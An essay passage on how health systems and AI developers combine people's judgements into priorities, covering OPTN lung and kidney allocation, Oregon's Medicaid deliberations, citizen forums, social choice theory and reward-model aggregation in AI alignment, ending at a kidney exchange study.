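Blood type had a weight of 5, but no patient could get more than 0.455 of those points, probably because the committee had chosen a steep curve that kept most of the points for patients who could accept almost no donors. On the curve that OPTN uses for immune sensitivity and height, someone who can't accept half of all donors gets only 9 per cent of the available points, and 0.455 is about 9 per cent of 5.

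As a result, a group A patient needed 30 more days of predicted survival after a transplant to overtake an otherwise identical group O patient, compared with 343 more days once the error was corrected.

The simulations should have revealed the problem but instead predicted more transplants for group O. OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) explains that the program had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood group, including incompatible ones. Running the program again would have repeated the mistake. OPTN found it by comparing the predictions with real transplants, then held a two-week public consultation and introduced the new points on 27 September 2023, less than seven months after the launch.

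Lyden and colleagues estimate that the correction raised the transplant rate for group O by 29 per cent, although that rate remained the lowest of any group. They also estimate that if OPTN had used the new points from the start, group O patients would have had about 58 more transplants and five fewer deaths. Other patients would have had about five more deaths, so total deaths would have stayed at about 105. The correction does not seem to have saved lives overall, so the case for it is that it shared the risk more fairly.

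When a patient's lung score looked wrong, doctors could also ask a review board to raise it, which was a form of hand adjustment. The number of registrations with such a request rose from 169 to 307 in the first year. Monthly requests fell after the blood-group correction and then levelled off, which suggests that some doctors had been using them to correct the same fault for individual patients.

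### More weight for distance

A priority order works only if people follow it. In October 2025 HRSA documented a rise in allocation out of sequence, in which organisations pass over patients higher on the list and place organs with patients lower down. The rise coincided with the new lung score, which had spread the top candidates over more distant hospitals. The lung committee wanted to do more for patients in blood group O, but OPTN's board told it to simplify the logistics first.

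OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) describes the emergency change that the board voted for on 20 November 2025. The change produced today's weights by raising the weight for nearness from 10 to 15 per cent and cutting every other weight by about an eighteenth. The board also replaced the distance scale, and this had a much bigger effect on some patients. Although the weight rose by only half, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor now scores 9 points less than one 400 nautical miles away, up from about 1.3 points less under the old scale.

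In February 2026, patient groups complained in a letter published by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) that the board appeared to have overridden the lung committee's unanimous advice. They argued that the problem of out-of-sequence allocation had largely resolved itself for lungs. The board can reply that even well-chosen weights do little for patients the system skips. But participants in the 2020 exercise had given nearness about 10 per cent of the weight, and the board made its change before public comment.

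OPTN's monitoring plan lists 7 May 2026 as the start date for the new rules. They expire after 12 months unless the board adopts or replaces them following public comment.

### Kidneys, livers and the pause

OPTN asked a better question for kidneys. A joint kidney and pancreas working group helped choose the criteria, and in early 2022 participants compared descriptions of patients, such as one who can no longer have dialysis and one who lives a short drive from the donor hospital. A few days into the exercise, OPTN had to clarify that the patient compared with the nearby one was very far away and that the kidney would need a very long flight. Some participants still added details of their own, including one who assumed that the child in the comparison had since turned 18.

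*Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports 431 responses, 65 per cent of them from transplant hospital professionals, 10 per cent from patients and 1 per cent from the general public and others. Participants ranked the patient without dialysis first and the nearby patient last. They also put the patient without dialysis ahead of a child, and one participant's reason was that the child could wait. The lung committee, by contrast, had preferred children to urgent adults by 13 votes to one.

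Because hospital professionals dominated the sample, Larkin also gives results that weight all six participant groups equally. This reduces the professionals' influence but creates another distortion, since the four or so members of the general public then have as much combined weight as about 280 professionals.

OPTN's *Update on continuous distribution of livers and intestines* reports that OPTN ran a similar exercise for livers. But in July 2025 HRSA told OPTN to pause all new work on composite scores until it had made progress on allocation out of sequence. HRSA set no end date for the pause. HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) argues that OPTN should deal with known problems in its existing rules before it writes new ones. Board minutes from OPTN (2025) record that many members opposed the pause, and that one asked why HRSA had consulted the previous board but only informed the new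 one.

In January 2026 OPTN's executive committee approved early work on a project called "Optimizing Liver Allocation", but this changed no rules, according to the committee's minutes (OPTN, 2026). Lungs were still the only organ with a composite score, and the results of the kidney exercise, held nearly four years earlier, had not affected who received a kidney.

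## What changes when people deliberate

The Oregonians who rated symptoms by telephone answered alone, as people who compare chatbot replies for a reward model usually do. In early 1990 the state also tried deliberation, in which people receive information and discuss their reasons before reaching a judgement. The law behind the list required community meetings to "build a consensus on the values" that would guide spending. Oregon Health Decisions, a non-profit group, ran 47 of the meetings for the commission.

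### Oregon's community meetings

The meetings drew 1,048 people in all, with three at the smallest and 120 at the largest. Nagel, in *Combining Deliberation and Fair Representation in Community Health Decisions*, describes the standard format, which took at least two hours:

1. For half an hour, the organisers briefed everyone, partly with a slide show.
2. For the next hour, groups of six to ten people talked through eight cases of patients who needed care. Each group then sorted nine kinds of care into "essential", "very important" and "important".
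3. In the last half hour, the groups reported their judgements to the whole meeting.

The organisers then counted how often each value came up in the final half hour and ranked thirteen of them. *The Oregon Plan* lists them in order: prevention, quality of life, cost-effectiveness, ability to function, equity, effectiveness of treatment, benefit to many rather than few, treatment for mental illness and addiction, personal choice, community compassion, impact on society, length of life, and personal responsibility.

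This order shows how often people talked about each value, which may differ from how much they cared about it. People seldom argue for something everyone in the room takes for granted, so length of life could come twelfth even if nobody thought it unimportant. The materials may also have suggested some of the answers. One of the nine kinds of care was preventive care that "definitely can prevent" an early death or a loss of quality of life. Few people would call that unimportant, and the description contains both of the top-ranked values.

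Most of the participants worked in health care. *The Oregon Plan* puts the share at 56 per cent and Nagel puts it at 69.2 per cent, possibly because his figure includes mental health workers. Two-thirds were college graduates and about a third had incomes of $50,000 or more. Only 4.4 per cent, or about 46 participants statewide, were on Medicaid. Mental health and addiction workers attended in large numbers, and Nagel thinks this was probably because they wanted the plan to cover their services. Their field was the only branch of medicine among the thirteen values.

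The president of Oregon Health Decisions told Congress that meetings with more poor people had raised much the same values as other meetings. This is a weak test, because Medicaid recipients made up at most 14.3 per cent of attendance in any county.

### From thirteen values to a ranked list

An official can't work out from a value such as prevention whether a vaccination should come before a hip replacement, or how many hip replacements a thousand vaccinations are worth. The commission had hoped to get numbers by asking people at the meetings to fill in a questionnaire, but the organisers wanted to keep the time for discussion. Nagel thinks this was fortunate, since numbers from such an unrepresentative group might have been treated as binding.

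So the commissioners had to interpret the values themselves when they ranked their 17 categories in 1991. Nagel sees the public's top two values in the result. By his count, five of the first nine categories were preventive, and the lowest places went to care that does little for quality of life. But the first and third categories were for treatments that prevent death, although length of life had come twelfth among the thirteen values. Less effective preventive care for adults ranked sixteenth.

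In 2006, the Health Services Commission gave prevention and long-term illness more priority, and its task force found support for the change in the values people had expressed at four sets of public forums since 1990. Yet the new ranking reversed the priorities of 1991. If the public's values were compatible with both rankings, they did not determine which one the commission should choose.

*Interpreting public input into priority setting* distinguishes two ideals of public involvement that were popular in the 1990s. One is to measure people's values accurately and put them into a formula, and Oregon's telephone survey followed this ideal. The other is to turn public discussion into decisions. Oregon's meetings did this only in part, because the people who discussed the values did not make the decisions.

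The most influential deliberation in Oregon took place among the eleven commissioners. *Oregon Medicaid Priority-Setting*, from the Harvard research centre CHDS, summarises a recent study of the commission's minutes from 1990 and 1991. Poor data, short deadlines and public pressure led to frustration and conflict, and the commissioners increasingly relied on their collective judgement. The researchers regard giving such decisions to a citizen commission, instead of to experts or elected officials, as Oregon's main innovation. The term "citizen commission" overstates the role of lay people, since most members were health professionals.

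### Sixty people in York

Oregon's organisers recorded which values people discussed, but not whether discussion changed anyone's mind. Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson (1999) set out to measure this. They wrote to 1,000 randomly chosen patients from two general practices in York, and 207 agreed to take part. The researchers invited 72 of them, balanced by age and sex, and 60 came.

Ten groups of five to seven people met twice, two weeks apart, for about two hours each time. Participants filled in a questionnaire early in the first meeting and answered three of its questions again at the end of the second. In between, they discussed their answers and made group decisions about imaginary patients. The researchers deliberately gave them no extra information.

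At the start, about half of the participants wanted to give lower priority to smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs, but by the end many of them no longer did. Across the questionnaire's 21 characteristics, participants changed 105 answers from higher or lower priority to "the same priority", and only 17 the other way. Fewer people wanted to put the elderly first. Participants also became less keen to give the public a bigger say in priorities, and less hostile to health service managers.

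If the changes had come only from careless answers, moves in the two directions should have roughly balanced. They split 105 to 17, which is good evidence of a real shift. But the study had no comparison group that answered twice without meeting, so some of the change could have come from two weeks of private thought.

One of the repeated questions was more general. It asked what priority people should get if they are largely responsible for their own illness:

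| Priority | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 3 | 0 |
| The same | 40 | 39 |
| Lower | 17 | 21 |

The totals barely changed, even though 18 of the 60 participants switched. Nine moved from the same priority to lower priority and six moved in the opposite direction, so comparing only the totals would miss most of the switching.

The table also shows that, after discussion, participants were more willing to treat smokers equally, but no more willing to treat people equally if they had caused their own illness. This makes it harder to say that discussion simply made people more tolerant. Perhaps participants came to doubt that smokers are responsible for their illnesses, or perhaps it is easier to penalise an abstract group than a habit that another participant has. Smokers and non-smokers still differed at the end, when 20 per cent of smokers and 40 per cent of non-smokers wanted lower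 priority for people responsible for their own illness.

Dolan and colleagues think participants had realised how complicated the choices were and were not denying the need to choose. This seems plausible, but it makes the answers less useful for ranking. An answer of "the same priority" means officials should leave smoking out of the formula, but it doesn't settle which of two patients should get the only available bed.

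### Three weekends in the Netherlands

The Dutch forum gave its participants much more time and information. *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare* (Jansen, Baltussen and colleagues, 2020) describes how 24 citizens spent three weekends in late 2017 discussing what public insurance should cover. They worked through eight cases, including dental braces, Alzheimer's disease, hip replacements for elderly people and a very rare disease, spending two to three hours on each. They also questioned an ethicist, a health economist and a former member of the committee that advises on coverage.

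The researchers interviewed eight of the 24 at home before and after the forum. Beforehand, some believed that the health budget could pay for all basic care, or that the government could make up any shortfall by cutting other budgets. Afterwards, all eight accepted that the health budget could not cover everything. A parallel study, in which participants ranked statements before and after the forum, also found more support for setting priorities and more concern about cost.

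Most of them still did not accept the QALY after accepting that money is limited. Two thought cost per QALY was a suitable tool, provided that officials paid more where the medical need was greater. Another objected that it discriminates against the elderly.

Three weekends of talking about scarcity also did not remove the rule of rescue. Before the forum, three of the eight said insurance should always cover treatment for life-threatening conditions, and afterwards five did. The interviews were open-ended, so people may have held views they did not mention, and eight people are too few to show a trend. Still, the result counts against the idea that the urge to rescue is a first reaction that disappears once people think about costs.

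### Why people changed their minds

Jansen and colleagues asked the eight what had changed their opinions. Seven mentioned discussing concrete cases and questioning one another's arguments. Five mentioned the experts, and three mentioned other participants' personal experiences. People can misjudge what has influenced them, but the answers suggest that deliberation works in several ways, with different effects.

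New information had its clearest effect on views about money, which participants connected with what the experts had told them. But the York groups changed their views without any new information. Discussion also does not guarantee that people learn what organisers want to teach. *Evaluating community deliberations about health research priorities* reports that 519 people from underserved communities in Michigan, who met in 47 groups, knew more about health inequalities afterwards but no more about health research.

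Having to give reasons can expose a weak position. One Dutch participant first suggested that patients with rare diseases could pay for their treatment through crowdfunding. He dropped the idea because he came to think it wrong to make ill people raise the money, and because crowdfunding would be too slow.

Personal stories had a more questionable effect. Before the forum, one participant wanted insurance to cover only treatments with evidence that they work. Afterwards she thought a doctor's opinion was enough unless officials had to choose between two treatments. She said other participants' stories had persuaded her. Four of the eight ended up willing to accept the word of doctors or patients. One person moved the other way and wanted to save money by refusing unproven treatments.

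Swiss citizens reached nearly the opposite conclusion in a similar exercise. According to *Swiss-CHAT*, groups who traded one kind of insurance cover against another tended to cut treatments with little proof or added value, whatever they cost, and spent most of the savings on long-term care. The results may have differed because the Swiss groups had to say where the money would go. A story about a patient who wants a treatment doesn't show the people who would lose care to pay for it.

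Learning what other people would lose from a choice can reduce support for a principle that sounds attractive on its own, as it did for severity weights in NICE's 2025 workshops. It can also make people more generous. *Solidarity and cost management* cites American studies in which deliberation led people to give higher priority to the uninsured.

### Who takes part, and who leads

Whether these changes are improvements depends partly on who takes part. Nagel's rule is that the more time and effort an activity demands, the fewer people will volunteer for it. Those who do volunteer tend to be better educated, or to have a job or a cause at stake. Oregon therefore had a fairly representative survey that left people no time to think, and the meetings that did give them time were not representative.

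Nagel's remedy is to choose participants systematically and pay them, and the Dutch organisers did both. Their first invitation said only that the forum would discuss a social issue, so it gave people with a special interest in health care no extra reason to accept. Random invitations have limits, since four out of five people invited to the York study did not accept. The Michigan organisers deliberately recruited a higher proportion of people from minority groups than in the general population.

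The most confident members of a representative group can still dominate it. Nagel cites research showing that people of lower status have less influence in mixed groups, and suggests separate groups for Medicaid recipients and the uninsured. Oregon could have asked such groups whether they preferred the new plan to the existing one. Apparently nobody asked them, although their agreement would have been the best moral argument for the plan.

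Good facilitators seem to help. In Michigan, where professionals led the discussions, people took part fairly evenly. Organisers can also ask for final answers in private. *Setting priorities* describes a British citizens' jury, a small panel that discussed the subject over several days. All 16 jurors agreed that there should be a national council for priority setting. They gave the same answer in a private questionnaire, which makes it less likely that some had merely gone along with the others.

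In York, the people who changed their views were spread across the ten groups. If a few forceful speakers had caused the changes, the changes should have clustered in some groups. But the same two researchers moderated every group, so the pattern can't rule out their influence. They tried to stay passive, but participants could still have guessed what two academics would think of penalising smokers.

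Organisers have more influence when they also choose the cases and the experts. A sceptic could say the Dutch forum taught participants to accept the budget, since they heard from a health economist and a former coverage adviser and trusted expert knowledge. The best reply is that the participants chose the questions, and that no budget can pay for everything. But the size of the health budget is a political question. Some participants had arrived wanting to fund health care by spending less on other things, and a forum that treats the budget as fixed leaves out that option.

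### Better judgements or only different ones?

Discussion can also harden opinions. In *Does deliberation make a difference?*, Abelson, Eyles and colleagues (2003) used a controlled design to compare people who deliberated to different degrees while setting health goals for their community. More deliberation seemed to make views more open to change, but it could also make them more entrenched. The York groups mostly moved towards treating people equally rather than polarising. But they were discussing imaginary patients, and their views might have become more entrenched if the decision had affected their own hospital.

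Nobody knows how long the changes in York and the Netherlands lasted. Dolan and colleagues gave out their last questionnaire before people left the second meeting, and Jansen and colleagues finished their interviews within weeks of the forum. If someone returns to their old opinion a year later, it is hard to say which of the two opinions officials should have used.

The deeper difficulty is that researchers can't check whether smokers deserve equal priority the way they can check a doctor's prediction of survival. People gave their second answer after more thought, which is a reason to prefer it, but not a decisive one, because they can also reason their way into mistakes or give in to pressure.

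Part of the case for deliberated judgements can be tested without knowing which judgements are right. If someone wants to fund every treatment because they think there is enough money, and then learns that there isn't, their later judgement rests on a more accurate understanding of the choice. The Dutch participants' new views on cost pass this test, but their new willingness to fund treatments on a doctor's word does not, because nothing they learned made such treatments more likely to work. Consistency is another test, and it is doubtful whether the York participants passed it, because they treated smokers differently from people responsible for their own illness. The case for deliberated judgements is therefore strong where people's first answers rest on a factual mistake, and much weaker where only their values change.

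Some supporters of deliberation value it more for making decisions acceptable than for improving them. *Solidarity and cost management* cites American studies in which participants became more willing to abide by their group's decision even when they had chosen differently themselves. In Michigan, participants on average said they would trust a process like theirs to inform funding decisions, and those who thought well of the discussions were the most likely to say so.

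This advantage may not extend to people who were not there. They still have their first reactions, and 24 well-informed citizens can't deliberate on behalf of millions unless those millions have some reason to trust them. The Dutch participants seem to have understood this. Most wanted officials to explain how they had used citizens' arguments, and half said that citizens' opinions should be weighed alongside those of others and never decide the matter alone.

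Citizens' juries are also expensive. Dolan and colleagues estimated that one cost up to £20,000 in the late 1990s, so officials can't hold one for each of several hundred treatments. They could hold a few on questions that affect the whole ranking, such as whether to count a patient's lifestyle, and use surveys for the rest.

Even after long discussion, people may not agree. *Reasoning in the valuation of health‐related quality of life* reports a pilot study of whether groups could deliberate about how bad different states of health are. The participants never agreed on a solution. The British jurors all wanted a national council but disagreed about what it should do. Thirteen wanted it to set guidelines for local decisions, two wanted it to define what the health service would provide, and one thought it could do both. Officials who want a single answer from such a group still need a rule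 for combining its members' views.

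## How the aggregation rule changes the result

When people still disagree after discussion, someone has to choose a rule for combining their views. Several rules look fair, but they can put different patients first when applied to the same answers. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into one decision, explains why.

### One kidney, three patients

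Suppose one kidney is available for three patients. Asha is the youngest, Ben has waited longest, and Carla will die soon because she can no longer have dialysis. A hundred people rank the three and rate the strength of each claim from 0 to 100. They fall into three groups:

| Group | Ranking | Asha | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 people | Asha, Ben, Carla | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 35 people | Ben, Carla, Asha | 50 | 70 | 60 |
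| 25 people | Carla, Asha, Ben | 10 | 0 | 100 |

- *Plurality* counts first choices. Asha wins with 40.
- *Pairwise majority* compares two patients at a time. Asha beats Ben by 65 to 35, Ben beats Carla by 75 to 25, and Carla beats Asha by 60 to 40. The result is a cycle, so nobody wins.
- The *Borda count* gives two points for each first place and one for each second. Ben wins with 110, ahead of Asha on 105 and Carla on 85.
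- The *mean rating* favours Carla, with 62 against 44.5 for Ben and 44 for Asha.

Three rules choose three different patients, and the fourth chooses nobody. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which three well-known voting rules produce three different orders from the same 23 ballots. The rule matters most where people are divided. If 90 of the 100 had ranked Carla first, all three ranking-based rules would have chosen her.

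Carla has the highest mean because 25 people feel strongly about her, or at least used the scale as if they did. If the group of 40 had also used the whole scale, giving scores of 100, 50 and 0, Asha would have won with 60 to Carla's 46. Oregon's participants also used different parts of the scale, and anyone who knows that officials will take the mean has a reason to exaggerate.

Conitzer and colleagues point out that the median, or middle rating, is harder to manipulate. Carla's median is 60 and the other two have medians of 50, whether or not the group of 40 exaggerates. But Carla's median would be the same if her 25 supporters had rated her 61 instead of 100, so it also leaves out how much they care.

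### What the mean hides

In the Office of Technology Assessment's wheelchair example, a group that agreed on 0.5 and a group split evenly between 0 and 1 had the same mean. Suppose officials compare a treatment that ends the need for a wheelchair with an equally expensive one whose benefit everyone rates at 0.4. The wheelchair treatment has the higher mean benefit in both groups, so it ranks first. Everyone in the first group agrees with that ranking, but half of the second group think the treatment has no benefit.

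The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0 in the united group and 0.5 in the divided one. According to *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, some of Oregon's standard deviations were close to 0.30. Ratings spread evenly over the entire scale would give about the same figure. The Office also notes that average weights tend to be similar across groups. This doesn't show that people agree, because two groups that are both evenly divided will have the same mean.

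### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered whether any rule for combining rankings could meet four conditions:

1. It works for every possible set of individual rankings.
2. It always produces a complete order with no cycles.
3. If everyone ranks A above B, the final order does too.
4. Whether A finishes above B depends only on how people rank A against B.

Arrow proved that with at least three options and a finite group of two or more people, the only rules that meet all four are dictatorships. In a dictatorship, whenever one particular person prefers A to B, the final order puts A above B, whatever everyone else thinks.

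Pairwise majority fails the second condition in the kidney example. The Borda count fails the fourth, because its ranking of Ben and Asha depends on whether Carla is on the list. With Carla listed, it puts Ben above Asha, although 65 people prefer Asha. If Carla were removed, Asha would rank above Ben, even though no one had changed their mind. Critics of the analytic hierarchy process complain of a similar reversal.

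Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a rule for combining rankings must at least partly give up the fourth condition to avoid giving a few people all the power. The theorem doesn't show that all rules are equally bad or that they fail often.

Another approach is to give up the first condition when people's preferences follow a suitable pattern. Suppose the options are a small, a medium and a large budget, and everyone likes a budget less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. If the number of voters is odd, majority voting then produces no cycles, and the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. With three options, this pattern requires that nobody ranks one of them last. The kidney example doesn't fit the pattern because each patient comes last for one of the groups.

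Ratings avoid the theorem in a different way, because Arrow allowed only rankings as input. The mean rating meets all four conditions if people's ratings of Asha and Ben stay the same when Carla joins the list. But averaging also requires one person's 60 to mean the same as another's. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues explain in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) that an average makes sense only if there is some way to compare how strongly different people feel.

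### How choices become scores

To turn reviewers' choices into scores for a reward model, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

probability of choosing A over B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. A computer searches for the scores that make the observed choices most likely. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) describes how the same model can score kidney patients from pooled choices.

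The model has one set of scores for everybody, so it treats disagreement as random error. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people differ in ways the data doesn't record, such as income, the scores rank options by their Borda count. Here that means how often an option wins on average against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any score.

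*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that options with more wins get higher scores when the model fits best. At the best fit, each option's predicted wins must equal its actual wins, since otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. A higher score always means more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins.

In the kidney example, Ben wins 55 per cent of his comparisons, Asha 52.5 per cent and Carla 42.5 per cent. Their fitted scores are about 0.13, 0.07 and −0.20 respectively. The model uses these scores to predict that 52 per cent of people prefer Ben to Asha, but only 35 per cent do.

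Small technical steps can change the aggregation rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the individual choices on each pair with the majority choice before fitting the model. An option's score then rises with the number of pairwise contests it wins. Each of the three patients wins one, so they would tie.

The choice of options also affects the result. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer reply X to reply Y, so X gets the higher score. Someone then adds a clumsier rewording of Y, which everyone likes slightly less than the original. X wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with either version. But Y wins 40 per cent against X and all of them against its own rewording, for an average of 70 per cent, so Y now scores higher than X. Language models often produce near-copies like this. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to replies that resemble many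 others, but someone has to decide how similar two replies must be to count as near-copies.

### Mild preferences and vital needs

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. Most users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college.

Suppose a paragraph about the grant takes 1 point of benefit from each of 80 well-off users and gives 30 points to each of 20 poorer users. The average gain is (20 × 30 − 80 × 1) ÷ 100 = 5.2 points, so the chatbot should include the paragraph if the aim is to do the most good on average. But 80 of the 100 users choose the reply without it, so the Bradley-Terry model scores that reply about 1.4 higher. The difference would be the same if the paragraph gave each poorer user 3,000 points.

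Averages can also favour the wrong minority. Twenty people who badly want a chatbot to insult their rivals could outweigh 80 who mildly object. Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if something hidden affects people's choices, any method that always turns the same choices into the same scores will sometimes rank options wrongly by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

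Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how bad the loss can be. They assumed that each person's benefit from an option lies between 0 and 1 and that people choose by a Bradley-Terry rule based on their own benefits. A number β, the same for everyone, sets how reliably people pick the option they prefer. Distortion is the best possible average benefit divided by the average that a method achieves. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

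(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best method achieves only about 40 per cent of the possible benefit in the worst case.

The proof uses a case in which comparisons between options don't reveal a minority's need. Suppose a fifth of people get a benefit of 1 from option X and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from X and 0.1 from each of the other options. At β = 5, the minority choose X 99 per cent of the time, and the rest choose it 38 per cent of the time because the difference matters little to them. Overall, X wins half its comparisons, and so does every other option. The average benefit is 0.20 from X and 0.08 from each of the others, but the comparisons don't show this difference, so a method can find X only by luck.

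Ordinary reward learning can do worse than this limit. Gölz and colleagues show that if nothing restricts how far training can move the system, distortion can be roughly β or higher when β is large, but it never exceeds the square of the formula, which is about 6.4 at β = 5. In practice, developers keep the trained system close to the original, and the worst-case distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The example behind that result depends on reviewers comparing replies that are very different from those the original system tends to produce. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether distortion can still grow exponentially when reviewers compare replies typical of the original system. All these figures are worst cases, so they don't show how much benefit real systems lose.

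A method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit with or without a restriction on training. It looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat on average in pairwise comparisons, rather than giving each reply a single score. In the kidney example, this mix would be a lottery giving Asha a 50 per cent chance, Carla 30 per cent and Ben 20 per cent. The lottery avoids breaking the cycle arbitrarily, but it still doesn't reflect how badly anyone needs the kidney.

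### When the model overrules everyone

The Borda result assumed that each reply could have any score. A real reward model must also score replies it has never seen, so it calculates scores from their features. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the model's score is a weighted sum of fixed features and each person ranks replies using the same features with their own weights. They proved that with a broad class of fitting methods, including Bradley-Terry, the model will rank reply B above reply A for some groups of people even though everyone in the group prefers A. The model can also contradict the majority ranking even when that ranking has no cycles and a weighted sum could reproduce it.

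*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that when the size of the weights is limited, the best fit to even one person's choices can contradict one of them. Suppose she judges replies on accuracy and tact, and cares far more about tact. Reply A is much more accurate than B and equally tactful. Reply C is very slightly more tactful and very slightly less accurate than B, so she prefers C to B, but A's large lead in accuracy makes it her favourite. Two of her three comparisons involve a large difference in accuracy, so the best fit puts nearly all the weight on accuracy and ranks B above C. With several people, disagreement can limit the weights in a similar way.

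More flexible models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that it can persist when scores are polynomials of any fixed degree, or come from a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded weights. For weighted sums, they could rule it out only in an idealised setting, where the comparisons are spread evenly across all directions and involve differences of equal size. Majority orders could still fail in that setting.

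This failure matters to developers even though large groups are rarely unanimous, because the voters can also be written principles, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's work. A reply that is more helpful and less toxic than another could then get the lower score.

Ge and colleagues designed a voting rule for weighted sums that respects both unanimity and majority orders. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes a practical algorithm that violates these two requirements less often than the Bradley-Terry model does.

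### Noise or values?

Averaging is well justified when people are trying to judge the same thing and make random mistakes. If reviewers are checking which of two replies has the right arithmetic, their disagreements are errors, and pooling many answers helps cancel them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry scores rank options by average benefit if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and if differences between these departures are often close to zero. The Pell Grant example violates these conditions because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about most other advice. Careless mistakes can violate them too, as in Oregon, where contradictory answers pulled the average weights towards zero instead of cancelling out.

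Repeating a question helps separate mistakes from differences in values. In the example that looks like coin tosses, suppose everyone compares X with the same alternative twice and chooses afresh each time. If people had no real preferences, half would give the same answer both times. In the example, 62 per cent would, because the minority almost always choose X. The Office reports that people rated health states consistently when researchers repeated the questions within several days. That test used the California scale, but it suggests that much of the spread in Oregon's ratings was not random error.

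Analysts can also check whether the disagreements follow a pattern, such as poorer students choosing differently from richer ones. Another warning sign is a poor fit, such as the prediction of 52 per cent for Ben when the true figure was 35. But a good fit doesn't rule out a problem, because equal scores fit the coin-toss data perfectly.

Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that estimate a range of scores for each reply, then measured how much of the variation the replies themselves explained. They used data in which some reviewers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version, the replies explained 89 per cent of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77 per cent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the two were combined without labels. The drop shows that something besides the replies affected the scores, but the measure can't show on its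 own whether that was a difference in values, because random error also lowers it.

### Asking for more than one choice

Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to work out how preferences vary across a population, if each person's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and some further conditions hold. Developers could then choose openly whether to maximise the average or give more weight to the people who do worst.

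Response times can also indicate how strongly people prefer one option. Echenique and colleagues assume that people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold, so they choose faster when they care more. If everyone has the same threshold, choices and response times together reveal the average preference, even with only one choice from each anonymous person. The method worked on simulated data and on choices between smaller payments now and larger ones later. The shared threshold is a strong assumption when people compare chatbot replies, since a careful reader may take longer than a careless one even if both care equally about the choice.

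Developers can also train a system to answer users differently depending on which groups they belong to, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) do in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Under the same assumptions about how people choose, and with enough data from each group, their system reaches the limit on distortion for every group named in advance, even if the groups overlap. In a test with ratings of four coffees, its distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

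A chatbot could use this method to tell poorer students about the Pell Grant without bothering richer ones, but the method can't settle who gets a kidney, because all the groups have to accept the same recipient.

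## Models trained on people's choices about who gets a kidney

Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative willing to give one, but the donor's blood or tissue type doesn't suit them. In a kidney exchange, two or more such pairs swap donors. Several countries use computers to find the swaps, because there are too many combinations for people to search. Different sets of swaps may help the same number of patients, so someone has to decide which patients get priority. Committees often set these priorities, but in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried to learn them from the public.

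### From 8,092 choices to eight scores

The researchers used Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They first asked 100 people to name characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to consider, and others that it ought not to. Age had 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, although the researchers had given it as an example. Health-related behaviour had 53 and 5, and general health 44 and 9. Having dependents came fourth, with 18 and 5, and the researchers left it out.

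They gave each of the top three characteristics two possible values, which made eight types of patient. Another 289 people then saw all 28 pairs of types and chose who should get a single kidney. The survey took them seven minutes on average. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the 8,092 choices:

| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other illness | Share of comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
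| 30 | One a month | None | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | One a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five a day | None | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | One a month | None | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | One a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five a day | None | 24% | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

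The model predicts that 81 per cent of people would choose the first type of patient over the second, since 1 ÷ (1 + 0.236) is 0.81. This does not mean that saving the first is worth four times as much as saving the second. Oregon made that kind of inference when it treated its ratings as exchange rates.

Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest number of patients the exchange can help, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that help that many. It therefore always helps three patients with low scores rather than two with high ones.

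### What the scores changed

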